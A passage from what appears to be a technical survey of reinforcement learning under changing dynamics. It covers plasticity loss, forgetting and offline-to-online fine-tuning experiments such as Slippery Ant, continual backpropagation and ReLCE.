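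Such a search can only find skills that a policy on the line already has. When Gaya and colleagues raised gravity by 50% for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the best of five policies scored about 1,400, compared with more than 7,000 under milder changes. With gravity halved, the best policy scored below zero. The method also needs a measured return from each trial, and a physical robot may fall over while trying policies that are later rejected.

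### Failures on the way to a good final score

All of these scores could look good even if the agent had failed repeatedly while adapting. Dong and colleagues examined this in a separate experiment in which their navigating robots practiced for 30 rounds. From round 16, the robots' turns became less effective without warning. A second copy of each system continued from the same saved state without the change, so the difference between the copies measures how much the shift reduced performance.

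The Rules system followed the language models' movement rules directly, without a learned controller. After round 30, it succeeded in almost all of its final tests, although the shift had caused additional failures during practice. In one run, after a period of substantial disruption, it finished its trips faster than the copy that had never experienced the shift. Each failed trip counted as 1,000 time steps. Before this experiment, a system with fixed default rules had averaged about 67 steps per trip in an unchanged environment, so one failure counted as much as about 15 average trips.

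A small loss from the shift can be misleading too. One system sometimes lost less than another but still took longer to reach its goals, because it had been slower from the start. An operator therefore needs to know both the loss caused by the shift and the performance after it.

Keeping the controller's learning from round to round had improved the average final result in an unchanged environment, but it did not consistently reduce how much the shift worsened results. JEPA-TTT, by contrast, benefited greatly from keeping its updates, and the difference may lie in when the learning took place. JEPA-TTT kept only updates made after the shift, on top of its pretrained model, while the navigating robots also carried over 15 rounds of practice from before the shift, when turns worked differently. The evidence from the robots is limited to one task and three runs, each with a different combination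 of random seed, initial turning or movement strength, and language models.

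## Simulation experiments with repeated or gradual change

An agent that recovers from one change in dynamics may not recover from later ones. A test with a single change cannot detect this, so some experimenters vary the dynamics gradually throughout a run, or change them again each time the agent has had time to adapt.

### Gradual change: Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to compare a learner with fixed copies of itself. The agent applies a torque to a hinged rod and has to swing it up and hold it upright. At each step, the simulator updates the rod's angular speed v:

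v ← v + (acceleration from gravity + acceleration from the torque − bv) × Δt.

As the damping coefficient b grows, the joint resists motion more. The agent observes the rod's position and speed but not b.

The damping grew roughly with the square of time, plus some noise, during a single run of 250,000 steps without resets. Behdin and colleagues saved the learner's policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved copies without further updates. These copies performed worse as the joint rusted, because they had learned to swing a looser rod and did not apply enough torque to a stiff one. The learner kept updating its policy and stayed close to the best possible performance.

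The control was the same experiment on a pendulum that did not rust. The early frozen copies had not yet learned to recover from bad positions, but the later ones did as well as the learner. Freezing a well-trained policy therefore did no harm by itself, so the gap on the rusting pendulum came from the rust.

When wear accelerates, a fixed retraining interval that works well for a new machine could be much too long for an old one. If b grew exactly in proportion to the square of time, only 1.4% of the total increase would occur in the first 30,000 steps, but 22% would occur between steps 210,000 and 240,000.

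The pattern held across 30 runs, though Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. A more important limitation is that the learner used a linear function of fixed features, which cover the possible states with overlapping grids, instead of a deep network. These features stay equally useful throughout a run, whereas a deep network's learned features can deteriorate.

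### Repeated sudden change: Slippery Ant

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested whether a deep network can keep adapting by training a simulated four-legged robot to move forward. They used PPO and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Every 2 million steps, the simulator drew a new friction coefficient between 0.02 and 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so values below 0.2 were as likely as values above it.

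Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO learned to walk well under the initial friction, but did worse and worse once the friction began to change. An agent that keeps its plasticity gets worse at each change in this test, then recovers.

Standard PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Twenty million steps would be a little over two days of operation for a robot acting 100 times a second. Experiments of this kind usually stop at about 3 million steps, too early to reveal the problem. Changing dynamics are therefore not the only cause, since the data an agent learns from changes with its behavior even in a fixed environment. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to forgetting as well as loss of plasticity, because the agent lost a good gait and then could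 not learn another.

They tried three remedies. The first was to retune Adam, the usual optimizer in deep reinforcement learning. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With standard settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second the last 1,000. If a gradient of size 100 arrives after a long run of gradients of size 1, the second average reacts too slowly to offset the jump in the first, and the next step is about 3.3 times the normal size. If both averages cover about 100 updates, that step is only 0.2 times normal. PPO with the retuned Adam did much better than standard PPO, but it also declined after the first two changes.

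The second remedy, L2 regularization, pulls every weight toward zero at each update. Combined with tuned Adam, it largely preserved the agent's ability to adapt. But the regularization had to be so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre gait, and some decline remained in tests on a two-legged robot.

Continual backpropagation did best when combined with tuned Adam and a weaker L2 penalty. With this combination, the agent lost little or no plasticity in Slippery Ant. The combination also prevented the decline in two other simulated robots.

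### How continual backpropagation works

A network starts with small random weights, and training gradually uses up this initial variety. Continual backpropagation keeps restoring some of it. Ordinary gradient descent continues, and after each update the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. **Score the units.** Each unit has a utility u, a running average of its influence on the next layer:

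   u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|,

   where h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A unit that is usually silent, or whose outgoing weights are tiny, has a low utility.
2. **Find the candidates.** Only units older than a set number of updates are eligible for replacement. In Slippery Ant, the minimum age was 10,000 updates.
3. **Decide whether to replace one.** The algorithm multiplies the number of candidates by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter. When the counter exceeds 1, the candidate with the lowest utility is up for replacement, and the counter drops by 1. With 256 candidates and a rate of 0.0001, this happens about once every 39 updates.
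4. **Restart the unit.** The unit gets new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights, utility and age become zero.

A new unit does not affect the network's output at first because its outgoing weights are zero. It also has zero utility, so without the age limit the algorithm would replace it before it had learned anything.

The utility measures only how useful a unit is for current data. During a long period on dry floors, a unit that matters only on ice can fall to the bottom of the ranking and have its weights reset. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the method preserves the ability to learn but does not address forgetting.

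### Why networks lose plasticity

A fresh network differs from one that has trained for a long time only in its weights and its optimizer's running averages. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of the initial weights that disappear during training.

**Inactive units.** Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for all the data, its output is always zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so training cannot make the unit active again unless the data change.

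A layer loses rank when its units remain active but become near-copies of each other. Effective rank measures roughly how many independent signals a layer carries. A layer with four equally strong signals has an effective rank of 4. If one signal accounts for 97% of the total strength and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, which leaves the network few distinct signals to use when it has to learn something new.

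Large weights can make the training objective curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. A step small enough to be stable in the sharply curved directions makes very slow progress in the rest.

As the ant robot's performance collapsed, most units in its networks became inactive, the rank fell and the weights grew. These changes were correlated with the collapse, but Dohare and colleagues found a case of plasticity loss that they do not explain. On a long series of image-recognition tasks, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse, but the share of inactive units, the rank and the size of the weights were about the same as without it.

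### Shrinking action noise

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause for agents like the ant. When actions are continuous, PPO usually computes an average action μ for each state and adds random noise with standard deviation σ, which it also learns. Noise lowers reward once the agent has a good gait, so training tends to shrink σ.

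Less noise makes each update more drastic. The gradient that tells PPO how to make an action a more likely is proportional to

(a − μ) / σ².

A typical action lies about σ away from the average, so the gradient is about σ/σ² = 1/σ. The curvature is 1/σ², and the largest stable step size in simple gradient descent is 2 divided by the curvature, or 2σ².

| Noise σ | Typical gradient | Curvature | Largest stable step size |
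|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

If an update moves the average action by 0.1, the old average action becomes 0.5% less likely when σ = 1 and 39% less likely when σ = 0.1. The second change is well beyond the 20% at which PPO's clipping usually takes effect. Clipping cannot prevent a single large step from overshooting that limit.

Grieco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gradient of PPO's full objective also grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and its curvature at least in proportion to 1/σ². To check this, they trained a simulated robot arm and reset σ to its starting value every 500 rounds. The gradient scaled as σ to the power −1.24 on average, and the curvature as σ to the power −2.20. But the fitted curvature at a given σ also rose about ninefold over the run, so noise was not the only influence on curvature.

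#### Results on Slippery Ant

Grieco and colleagues then repeated the Slippery Ant experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded σ. Reward and σ collapsed together, and the two remedies that prevented the collapse, L2 regularization and continual backpropagation, also kept σ larger. They ran two further tests to separate the effect of the noise from that of the rest of each method.

In the first, σ shrank as it does in standard PPO, but the learning rate fell in proportion to σ². The smaller steps prevented collapse, but the agent's reward stayed slightly above 2,000, while successful methods reached about 4,000. They did not restore its ability to adapt, perhaps because an agent with almost no noise rarely tries anything new.

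In the second test, standard PPO used the σ schedule recorded from the agent with L2 regularization. It performed about as well as that agent, although it had neither L2 regularization nor tuned Adam. The two agents' final policies also performed equivalently when tested without noise.

Continual backpropagation scored 20% lower in this noise-free test, which reverses the earlier ranking. Dohare and colleagues had compared the methods with their noise switched on. The methods end up with different amounts of noise, so that comparison mixes the quality of the gait with the score lost to noise. The new ranking is also uncertain, because the 2026 paper gives two values for the tuned Adam setting, 0.99 and 0.9, and a minimum unit age of 1,000 updates instead of 10,000. The age probably matters little, because Dohare and colleagues found performance insensitive to it.

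Grieco and colleagues conclude that noise alone can fully explain why the remedies work. Their second test is good evidence for this in Slippery Ant, but the claim cannot apply to loss of plasticity in general. Image classifiers, which choose no actions, also lose plasticity, as do game-playing agents that choose from a short list of buttons. The borrowed schedule is not yet a practical remedy, because it came from an agent that had already solved the problem with L2 regularization.

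#### Results on a robot arm

Resetting the noise is easier to implement. Grieco and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to move the gripper of a seven-joint Franka arm to a target position and orientation. They then locked the arm's base joint and continued training. One version began with σ reset to 1.0. The others kept their existing σ and received either no bonus or a bonus of varying strength for keeping the noise high. The version with the reset solved the new task within 100 rounds, or about 10 million simulated steps. A stronger bonus also helped, but less than the reset did.

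The researchers then ran one policy from each version on a physical arm with 50 targets. On a score where a perfect reach earns 0.1, the policy with the reset averaged 0.045 and the others averaged between −0.013 and −0.009. The difference is far too large to result from the choice of targets. Because the physical test used only one policy per version, it cannot show how much results vary between training runs, but the version with the reset also did better in simulation, where each version had 30 runs.

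Operators who plan to fine-tune a PPO policy could therefore check σ first. Raising it is easy and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, although the extra noise makes a physical machine move more erratically while it learns.

### Earlier evidence from games

Loss of plasticity drew attention before Slippery Ant became a standard test. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on a repeating sequence of five Atari games (*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). It played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next. In most games, it learned more slowly and reached a lower score each time it returned.

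Abbas and colleagues compared this with an idealized agent that starts afresh at every switch. They represented that agent by repeating Rainbow's scores from its first visit to each game. Rainbow eventually scored below this baseline, so its earlier training had begun to hurt its performance. Each curve averages only five runs, because some experiments took 50 days.

Switching games changes the images and the scoring as well as the dynamics. A milder test cycled through ten versions of one game, Breakout. The decline was steepest in versions that changed what the player could do with the ball, such as catching it or steering it after a bounce. In a similar test with Freeway, Rainbow recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it declined in only one version. Repeated change does not always destroy plasticity, and Abbas and colleagues found it hard to predict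 when plasticity would be lost.

They traced the decline to inactive units. In the last hidden layers, fewer than 1% of the units still produced a nonzero output. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, although the prediction errors were large. To fix this, they replaced ReLU with CReLU, which applies ReLU to both its input and the negative of its input. For an input of −3, ReLU outputs 0, while CReLU outputs 0 and 3. One of CReLU's two outputs is nearly always active, and Rainbow with CReLU learned at least as well on later visits as on the first.

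CReLU was less successful with PPO. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents through ten rounds of a simple maze game and a platform game. Between rounds, they scrambled the image, replaced the levels or added new ones. These shifts affect the agent's observations and surroundings more than its dynamics. In the maze game, CReLU helped when the levels changed but not when the image was scrambled. Resetting the final layer failed under all three shifts. Plasticity injection, which adds a fresh final layer on top of the old one, did worse than no remedy.

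The most reliable methods kept the weights close to their starting distribution:

- **Soft shrink and perturb** shrinks every weight by about a millionth after each update and adds a tiny random amount.
- **Regenerative regularization** pulls each weight toward its own initial value.

Both remedies run continuously, so they do not depend on detecting a shift. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer, also preserved learning on the training levels but was inconsistent on new ones. Combining it with soft shrink and perturb worked best overall. In Slippery Ant, however, shrink and perturb had no clear advantage over plain L2 regularization. Operators therefore need to test a remedy with the learning algorithm and the kind of shift it must handle.

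### When old conditions return

Although CReLU helped Rainbow keep its plasticity, the agent still forgot each game and had to relearn it on every return. It played 80 million frames of other games between visits, and its replay buffer held only the last 1 million.

One solution is to protect old skills within a single network. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, while PackNet reserves some of the weights for each task. Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues tested both in *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, using a sequence of five robot-arm tasks, such as closing a window and pushing an object. The tasks changed, not just the dynamics. The agents trained for a million steps on each task, and the table shows their average success rate on all five at the end of training.

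| Method | PPO | SAC (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | 16% | 21% |
| EWC | 38% | 82% |
| PackNet | 39% | 84% |

SAC's 21% with plain training is about what an agent would score if it remembered only the last of the five tasks. Protection against forgetting raised this to over 80%, but SAC with EWC or PackNet learned tasks more slowly in the sequence than from scratch, while plain SAC learned them faster. PPO forgot little with either method but still scored poorly, so forgetting cannot be its main problem. Dziarmaga and colleagues suspect that SAC benefits from its replay buffer.

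The other solution is to store information about each condition separately and recognize the condition when it returns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), by Hamadanian and colleagues, studies this in computer systems whose workload changes over time. Its framework sorts the current workload into one of several classes. The agent explores each class separately, and afterwards only fine-tunes its policy for that class. The first experiments switched artificially between recorded workloads to test whether the agent remembered common ones after training on a new one. Later experiments used recordings in which the job arrival rate changed naturally.

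Two alternatives did badly on the natural recordings, no better than a single agent trained with A2C, a basic on-policy algorithm. One was a DQN agent with both a long-term and a short-term replay buffer, a common precaution against changing conditions. The other looked for changes by checking whether a learned model still predicted the system's behavior. Hamadanian and colleagues explain that this second method suits highly predictable environments that change abruptly. Job arrivals are erratic, so a prediction error may just be ordinary variation.

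#### Stored policies or continuous updates

The invented figures from the earlier worked example illustrate when storage is useful. In that example, the online learner lost 2,720 in the first 100 episodes after a shift, by which time its loss had fallen to 8 per episode. If two conditions alternate every 100 episodes, and the learner has forgotten each condition by the time it returns, the learner loses 2,720 after every change.

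Suppose the operators save a copy of the policy at the end of the first visit to each condition. On later visits, the system takes 10 episodes to recognize the condition, losing 30 in each, and then runs the right copy for the remaining 90 episodes, losing 8 in each. The total loss for the visit is 300 + 720 = 1,020. If the system instead picks the wrong copy and loses 60 in each of the 100 episodes, the total is 6,000. Storing copies still gives a lower average loss unless the system picks the wrong copy on more than about a third of visits.

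Stored policies therefore work best when there are only a few conditions, each returns in nearly the same form, and the agent can quickly tell them apart. They would not have helped with the Rusting Pendulum, whose friction never returns to an earlier level. When a condition returns slightly altered, such as a familiar load on a more worn joint, a stored policy is a good starting point for fine-tuning.

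#### When to reset the network

Resetting the whole network restores its plasticity but erases its skills. This can help if the network learns more slowly than a new one, as Rainbow did in the Atari sequence. It is most practical for an agent with a large replay buffer, which can retrain on stored experience before it acts again. PPO keeps almost no old data, so after a full reset it performs like an untrained agent, and a physical robot would have to learn to walk from scratch.

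Partial resets can avoid much of this extra training. Dohare and colleagues found that, after 5,000 image-recognition tasks, a network partly reset by continual backpropagation needed 10 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy on a new task, while a fully reset network needed about 125. The partly reset network could still use features it had learned on earlier tasks.

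## Experiments on what goes wrong during fine-tuning

Even a network that can still learn may perform worse at first during fine-tuning. Researchers often see this in offline-to-online learning, in which an agent pretrains on a fixed dataset and then continues training by interacting with the environment. The score falls soon after the new training begins and can take thousands to hundreds of thousands of steps to return to its starting level, and until it does, the frozen policy would have done better.

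Most of these experiments use the same dynamics for pretraining and fine-tuning, so they show how fine-tuning fails but not how fast it restores performance after the dynamics change. An operator who fine-tunes after such a change may face the same failures in addition to the performance lost from the change.

### Wrong value estimates

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has to guess the value of actions that the dataset does not contain. Suppose ten such actions are each worth 50, and the guesses are typically off by 10 in either direction. The highest guess then averages about 65, so the agent prefers that action even though it is no better than the other nine. An agent learning online would try the action, receive 50 and correct its estimate, but an offline agent has no way to test its guess.

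Most offline algorithms therefore give unfamiliar actions low estimates or keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Low estimates cause a different problem once fine-tuning starts. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 80 but has an estimate of 40. The agent tries another action, worth 60, and raises that action's estimate to 60. The worse action now looks better, and the policy moves toward it until new experience has corrected both estimates. The Cal-QL algorithm is designed to prevent this by keeping the pretrained estimates on a realistic scale.

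The pretrained estimates may not be worth keeping. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, fine-tuned policies on six simulated robot-arm tasks, starting with either a pretrained value network or a random one. The pretrained network brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. It had learned the returns of the old policy, but fine-tuning requires the returns of the better policy it is working toward. These values differed even when the old policy already succeeded almost every time.

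More varied experience improved fine-tuning. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues trained several extra policies on the same data, ran all of them in the environment, and started learning the values from the pooled results. Fine-tuning then performed 26% better on average than with a pretrained value network. They did not test a dynamics shift, which would make the pretrained network's estimates even less accurate.

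### Losing skills needed later

Better value estimates would not prevent every drop in performance, because practice on one part of a task can damage the agent's skill at another. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain this by dividing a task's states into two groups. The agent easily reaches the CLOSE states from its starting point, but it must pass through them to reach the FAR states.

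A robot that can already pick up an object and put it in place might now have to open a drawer first. At first it cannot open the drawer, so all its new experience comes from CLOSE states. Each update improves how it handles the drawer but also changes the weights it uses to place objects. It collects no data from FAR states that would correct these side effects. By the time the robot can open the drawer, it has forgotten how to place the object and has to relearn it.

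Wołczyk and colleagues call this a state coverage gap. A related problem, the imperfect cloning gap, affects an agent that can handle both groups of states but is a slightly flawed copy of an expert. If the expert has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it survives 200 steps in 82% of attempts, while a copy with a 1% chance survives them in only 13%. The copy therefore gets little practice in FAR states, and its later skills decay while it corrects its early mistakes.

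A dynamics shift could plausibly create either gap. If a heavy load makes it hard for a robot to stand up, the robot will spend its first hours of fine-tuning learning to stand, and may get worse at climbing stairs in the meantime.

#### Four ways to retain skills

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four known remedies for forgetting:

- **EWC**, already tried on the sequence of robot-arm tasks, here protects the weights that mattered in pretraining.
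- **Behavioral cloning** stores states from pretraining and penalizes the network if its actions there depart from those of the pretrained policy.
- **Kickstarting** applies the same penalty, but in the states that the agent is visiting now.
- **Episodic memory** keeps old examples in the replay buffer, so it works only with off-policy algorithms.

The first experiment used NetHack, a game with randomly generated dungeons. The pretrained network had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so the later levels were FAR states. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score, which did not recover. With kickstarting, the network scored more than 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network. Behavioral cloning came second, while EWC did poorly.

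In Montezuma's Revenge, another video game, the agent was pretrained only on the seventh room and those after it, then had to play from the beginning. It needed about 20 million steps of fine-tuning to reach the seventh room. By then its success rate there had dropped considerably, and further practice did not fully restore it. Behavioral cloning and EWC kept the success rate steady.

The third test used a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. Its policy was pretrained on the last two stages. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, and within 100,000 steps the success rate at the final stage had fallen to zero. With behavioral cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Episodic memory was second best and EWC third.

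Kickstarting failed in the last two tests because it also pulls the agent toward the pretrained policy in CLOSE states, where that policy had never learned what to do. Behavioral cloning trains the agent to imitate the pretrained policy only in FAR states, so the agent can still learn new behavior in CLOSE ones. In NetHack, behavioral cloning also preserved the agent's ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon. Kickstarting preserved this ability less well because the agent did not reach the puzzle early in fine-tuning.

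The dynamics did not change in any of the three tests, so the old skills were still correct. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can stop a poor policy from improving. The same risk applies to a policy that was good until the dynamics changed, because the penalty will also preserve actions that no longer work. Operators would have to know which skills still work after the change.

### Protecting the policy or the old data

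Retention methods differ in what they protect. Some keep the agent close to its pretrained policy, and others keep training it on the old dataset. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose protecting whichever of the two is better, while leaving the agent enough room to learn. They break down the result of fine-tuning as follows:

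highest score = prior level − drop + gain.

The prior level is the pretrained policy's return or the average return in the dataset, whichever is higher. The drop is the prior level minus the lowest score during fine-tuning, and the gain is the highest score during fine-tuning minus the lowest. For example, if the policy scores 0.6, the dataset averages 0.4, and the score falls to 0.3 before climbing to 0.9, then the drop is 0.3, the gain is 0.6, and the equation becomes 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

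The comparison between policy and dataset defines three regimes:

- **Superior.** The policy is clearly better than the data. This is common when the data are poor. In one Hopper dataset, for example, the average return was 0.15, but a policy trained on it scored 1.00. The rule is to protect the policy.
- **Comparable.** The two are about equally good, so protecting either should work.
- **Inferior.** The policy is clearly worse than the data. In one task for a robot hand, every recorded attempt succeeded, but the pretrained policies almost never did. The rule is to keep using the data.

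Li and colleagues tried two ways of protecting the policy. One was a warmup, in which the agent collected 5,000 steps before its first update. The other kept the offline algorithm's penalties on unfamiliar actions. To protect the data, they drew half of each training batch from the old dataset and either continued from the pretrained weights or reset the network first.

The study combined 21 datasets with three pretraining algorithms, for 63 settings, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. In every setting, it compared the better of the policy-protecting methods with the better of the data-protecting methods.

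| Regime | Settings | Rule predicted the result |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 32 | 24 |
| Comparable | 8 | 2 |
| Inferior | 23 | 19 |
| **Total** | **63** | **45 (71%)** |

The rule predicted the opposite winner in only three settings. In the other 15 errors, it either predicted a winner where the methods tied or predicted a tie where one method won. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 settings, and always protecting the data in 25, so the rule clearly improves on both. Its poor accuracy in the comparable regime matters little, because the methods differed by less than 0.1 in six of those eight settings. An operator would still have to choose between the two versions of each approach, whereas Li and colleagues picked the better version of each after seeing the results.

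#### Small drops and large gains

The methods that best prevented a drop often limited later improvement. In the next table, the net gain is the highest score minus the prior level, so a negative number means the agent never reached that level.

| Method | Drop, superior | Net gain, superior, 50,000 steps | Net gain, superior, 500,000 steps | Net gain, inferior, 50,000 steps | Net gain, inferior, 500,000 steps |
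|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| Warmup | 0.39 | 0.17 | **0.47** | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Offline penalties | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.32 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Old data | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Old data and reset | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.42 | **0.10** |
| Old data and penalties | **0.12** | 0.13 | 0.27 | **−0.37** | −0.17 |

The drops are for runs of 500,000 steps. Results varied widely between settings, so the smaller differences mean little. In the superior regime, combining old data with penalties kept the average drop to 0.12 but led to the smallest final gain. A reset was the worst choice for a short run in that regime, but it nearly caught up by 500,000 steps. In the inferior regime, a reset had the best final result. The right method therefore depends on how long the agent will train and on the quality of the policy and data.

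All the datasets came from the same dynamics as the task. After a shift, operators can rerun the pretrained policy to measure its new performance, but the average return in the old dataset still reflects the old dynamics. The rule hasn't been tested on changed dynamics, so it offers little guidance yet on whether to keep old data after a shift.

### When the old data are gone

Sometimes operators cannot keep the old data, for reasons such as storage, privacy or licensing. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that a common training objective becomes harmful when the old data is unavailable. Their agents have one network that learns to imitate the actions in the training data and another that estimates the value of actions. In the simplest version, the first network proposes several actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value.

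While the old dataset is available, continued imitation keeps the network's proposed actions close to the behavior in that dataset. Once the dataset is gone, the agent can imitate only its own recent actions. The network forgets the variety it learned in pretraining and proposes an increasingly narrow range of actions. The agent then collects less varied experience, and its value estimates get worse too. Wołczyk and colleagues got good results from behavioral cloning because their agents imitated the pretrained policy's actions in stored states instead of their own recent actions.

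The remedy is to freeze the proposal network when fine-tuning begins and continue training only the rest of the agent. Islam and colleagues tested this with three algorithms on 35 simulated tasks for robot arms and walking robots. The table gives final success rates on two groups of tasks after a million steps of fine-tuning.

| Imitation stops after | Moving two cubes | Ant soccer |
|---|---|---|
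| 0 steps (frozen at once) | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Making the imitation objective ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. Collecting 25,000 steps with the pretrained policy before fine-tuning prevented it, but freezing still led to better final results.

Freezing the policy works only if it can represent several different good actions for the same state, because the value network can improve the agent only by choosing among the actions the policy proposes. When Islam and colleagues replaced such a policy with one that produces random variations around a single action, fine-tuning failed completely.

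A dynamics shift could cause trouble for the same reason. If a motor starts to respond at half strength, some of the old proposals may be strong enough to compensate, but if it starts to turn the wrong way, the right action may never appear among them. Islam and colleagues recommend freezing when the dynamics stay the same, but expect that an extreme shift may require the frozen part to adapt.

### Fine-tuning that ends too early

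Fine-tuning may not help within the time available, even when old skills are protected. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) had agents learn 12 simulated tasks by trial and error, pause to retrain on a record of their own experience, and then fine-tune for another 400,000 or 450,000 steps. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an agent that learns online for all 1.5 million steps scores 100.

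Fine-tuning with IQL, a standard offline algorithm, lowered the average score in almost all cases. On a hammering task, the score fell from 180 to 99. PEX, which keeps the old policy and trains a new one beside it, lowered the score on all nine tasks outside a simulated kitchen. Cal-QL raised the score more often, but its agents usually started fine-tuning from a much lower level, and on one kitchen task their score fell from 115 to 41.

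Whether fine-tuning improves a policy can depend on how long it runs. When IQL was used on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the score dropped sharply at first, recovered later, and was above its starting level after a million steps. After 450,000 steps, however, it averaged 102.5, compared with 108.4 before fine-tuning, so an operator who stopped there would have ended up with a worse policy. At 100 steps a second, 450,000 steps take 75 minutes and a million take almost three hours.

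Operators can avoid installing a worse policy by testing the new one against the old one first. Su and colleagues did something similar in the retraining stage before fine-tuning, using 50,000 steps to test saved versions and keeping the best. This raised the average in Hopper from 81 to 112. Testing uses up interaction with the environment, but it is usually safer than leaving an untested policy in use.

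### When the dynamics did change

In *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024) changed the dynamics between pretraining and fine-tuning, and again at the start of every episode. They multiplied the mass of each body part and the damping of each joint by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. The reward stayed the same.

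Their method, ReLCE, freezes the pretrained policy and trains a second one, the residual policy, to correct it. The robot carries out a weighted average of their actions:

a = 0.75 × a_old + 0.25 × a_residual.

A third network summarizes the last ten steps so that the residual policy can infer the current dynamics. Fine-tuning therefore turns a policy without memory into one that conditions on history. The table shows scores after 250,000 steps, averaged over three pretraining datasets for the first three robots.

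| Method | Uses pretrained policy | Infers dynamics from history | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent SAC | No | Yes | 36 | 9 | 13 | 93 |
| PEARL | No | Yes | 43 | 65 | 17 | 75 |
| Recurrent SAC as residual | Yes | Yes | 83 | 48 | 44 | 98 |
| PEX | Yes | No | 82 | 69 | 88 | 76 |
| Adaptive BC | Yes | No | **106** | 83 | 91 | 73 |
| ReLCE | Yes | Yes | 97 | **94** | **96** | **100** |

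The pretrained policy helped greatly on the three walking and hopping robots, where memory mattered less. Adaptive BC, which has no memory and fine-tunes the whole policy while adjusting how closely it imitates old actions, beat ReLCE on Hopper. Nakhaei and colleagues suspect that it learned to push harder whatever the robot's mass, a compromise that domain randomization can also produce. To check, they added the pendulum, where pushing harder doesn't work, and varied its mass from a quarter to five times the original. On this task, ReLCE did much better than Adaptive BC. On Hopper, ReLCE also coped better with changes outside the training range and with new kinds of change, such as a longer foot.

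Performance still dropped at first with ReLCE, because an untrained residual policy contributes a quarter of every action. Even a residual output of zero would weaken the old policy's commands by 25%. The fixed weights also limit the size of the correction. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the old policy commands 1, the robot cannot receive less than 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. ReLCE therefore could not reverse a strong command, as the more drastic shifts in the JEPA-TTT experiments would require.

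#### How a shift affects the initial drop

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fine-tuning on the original tasks with fine-tuning on changed ones. The changed tasks have stronger gravity (11.5 instead of 9.8), 20% more friction and added noise. They also reward forward speed less and penalize effort more, so the results do not isolate the effect of the changed dynamics.

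The paper's method, HiP3, pretrains a pool of policies that differ in how readily they take unfamiliar actions. It picks five of them for fine-tuning and chooses among the five at every step. In tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah, HiP3's average initial drop was 1.6 times as large on the changed tasks as on the original ones, while Cal-QL's was about four times as large.

HiP3 took about as long to recover in both cases. Over 24 runs, the median recovery took 12,000 steps and the longest took 38,000, or about two and six minutes at 100 steps a second. But recovery here means only a return to the score just before fine-tuning, which a shift in the dynamics may already have lowered. These step counts also omit the trial runs that HiP3 uses to pick its five policies. With 100 policies in the pool and up to 500 steps for each, the trial runs could take 50,000 steps, more than the longest recovery.

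The best policy to start from depended on whether the task had changed. On the original tasks, where the old data were a good guide, policies that avoided unfamiliar actions averaged 86 after fine-tuning, compared with 57 for those that favored high predicted rewards. On the changed tasks, where the old data were no longer a good guide, the cautious policies averaged 34 and the others 68.

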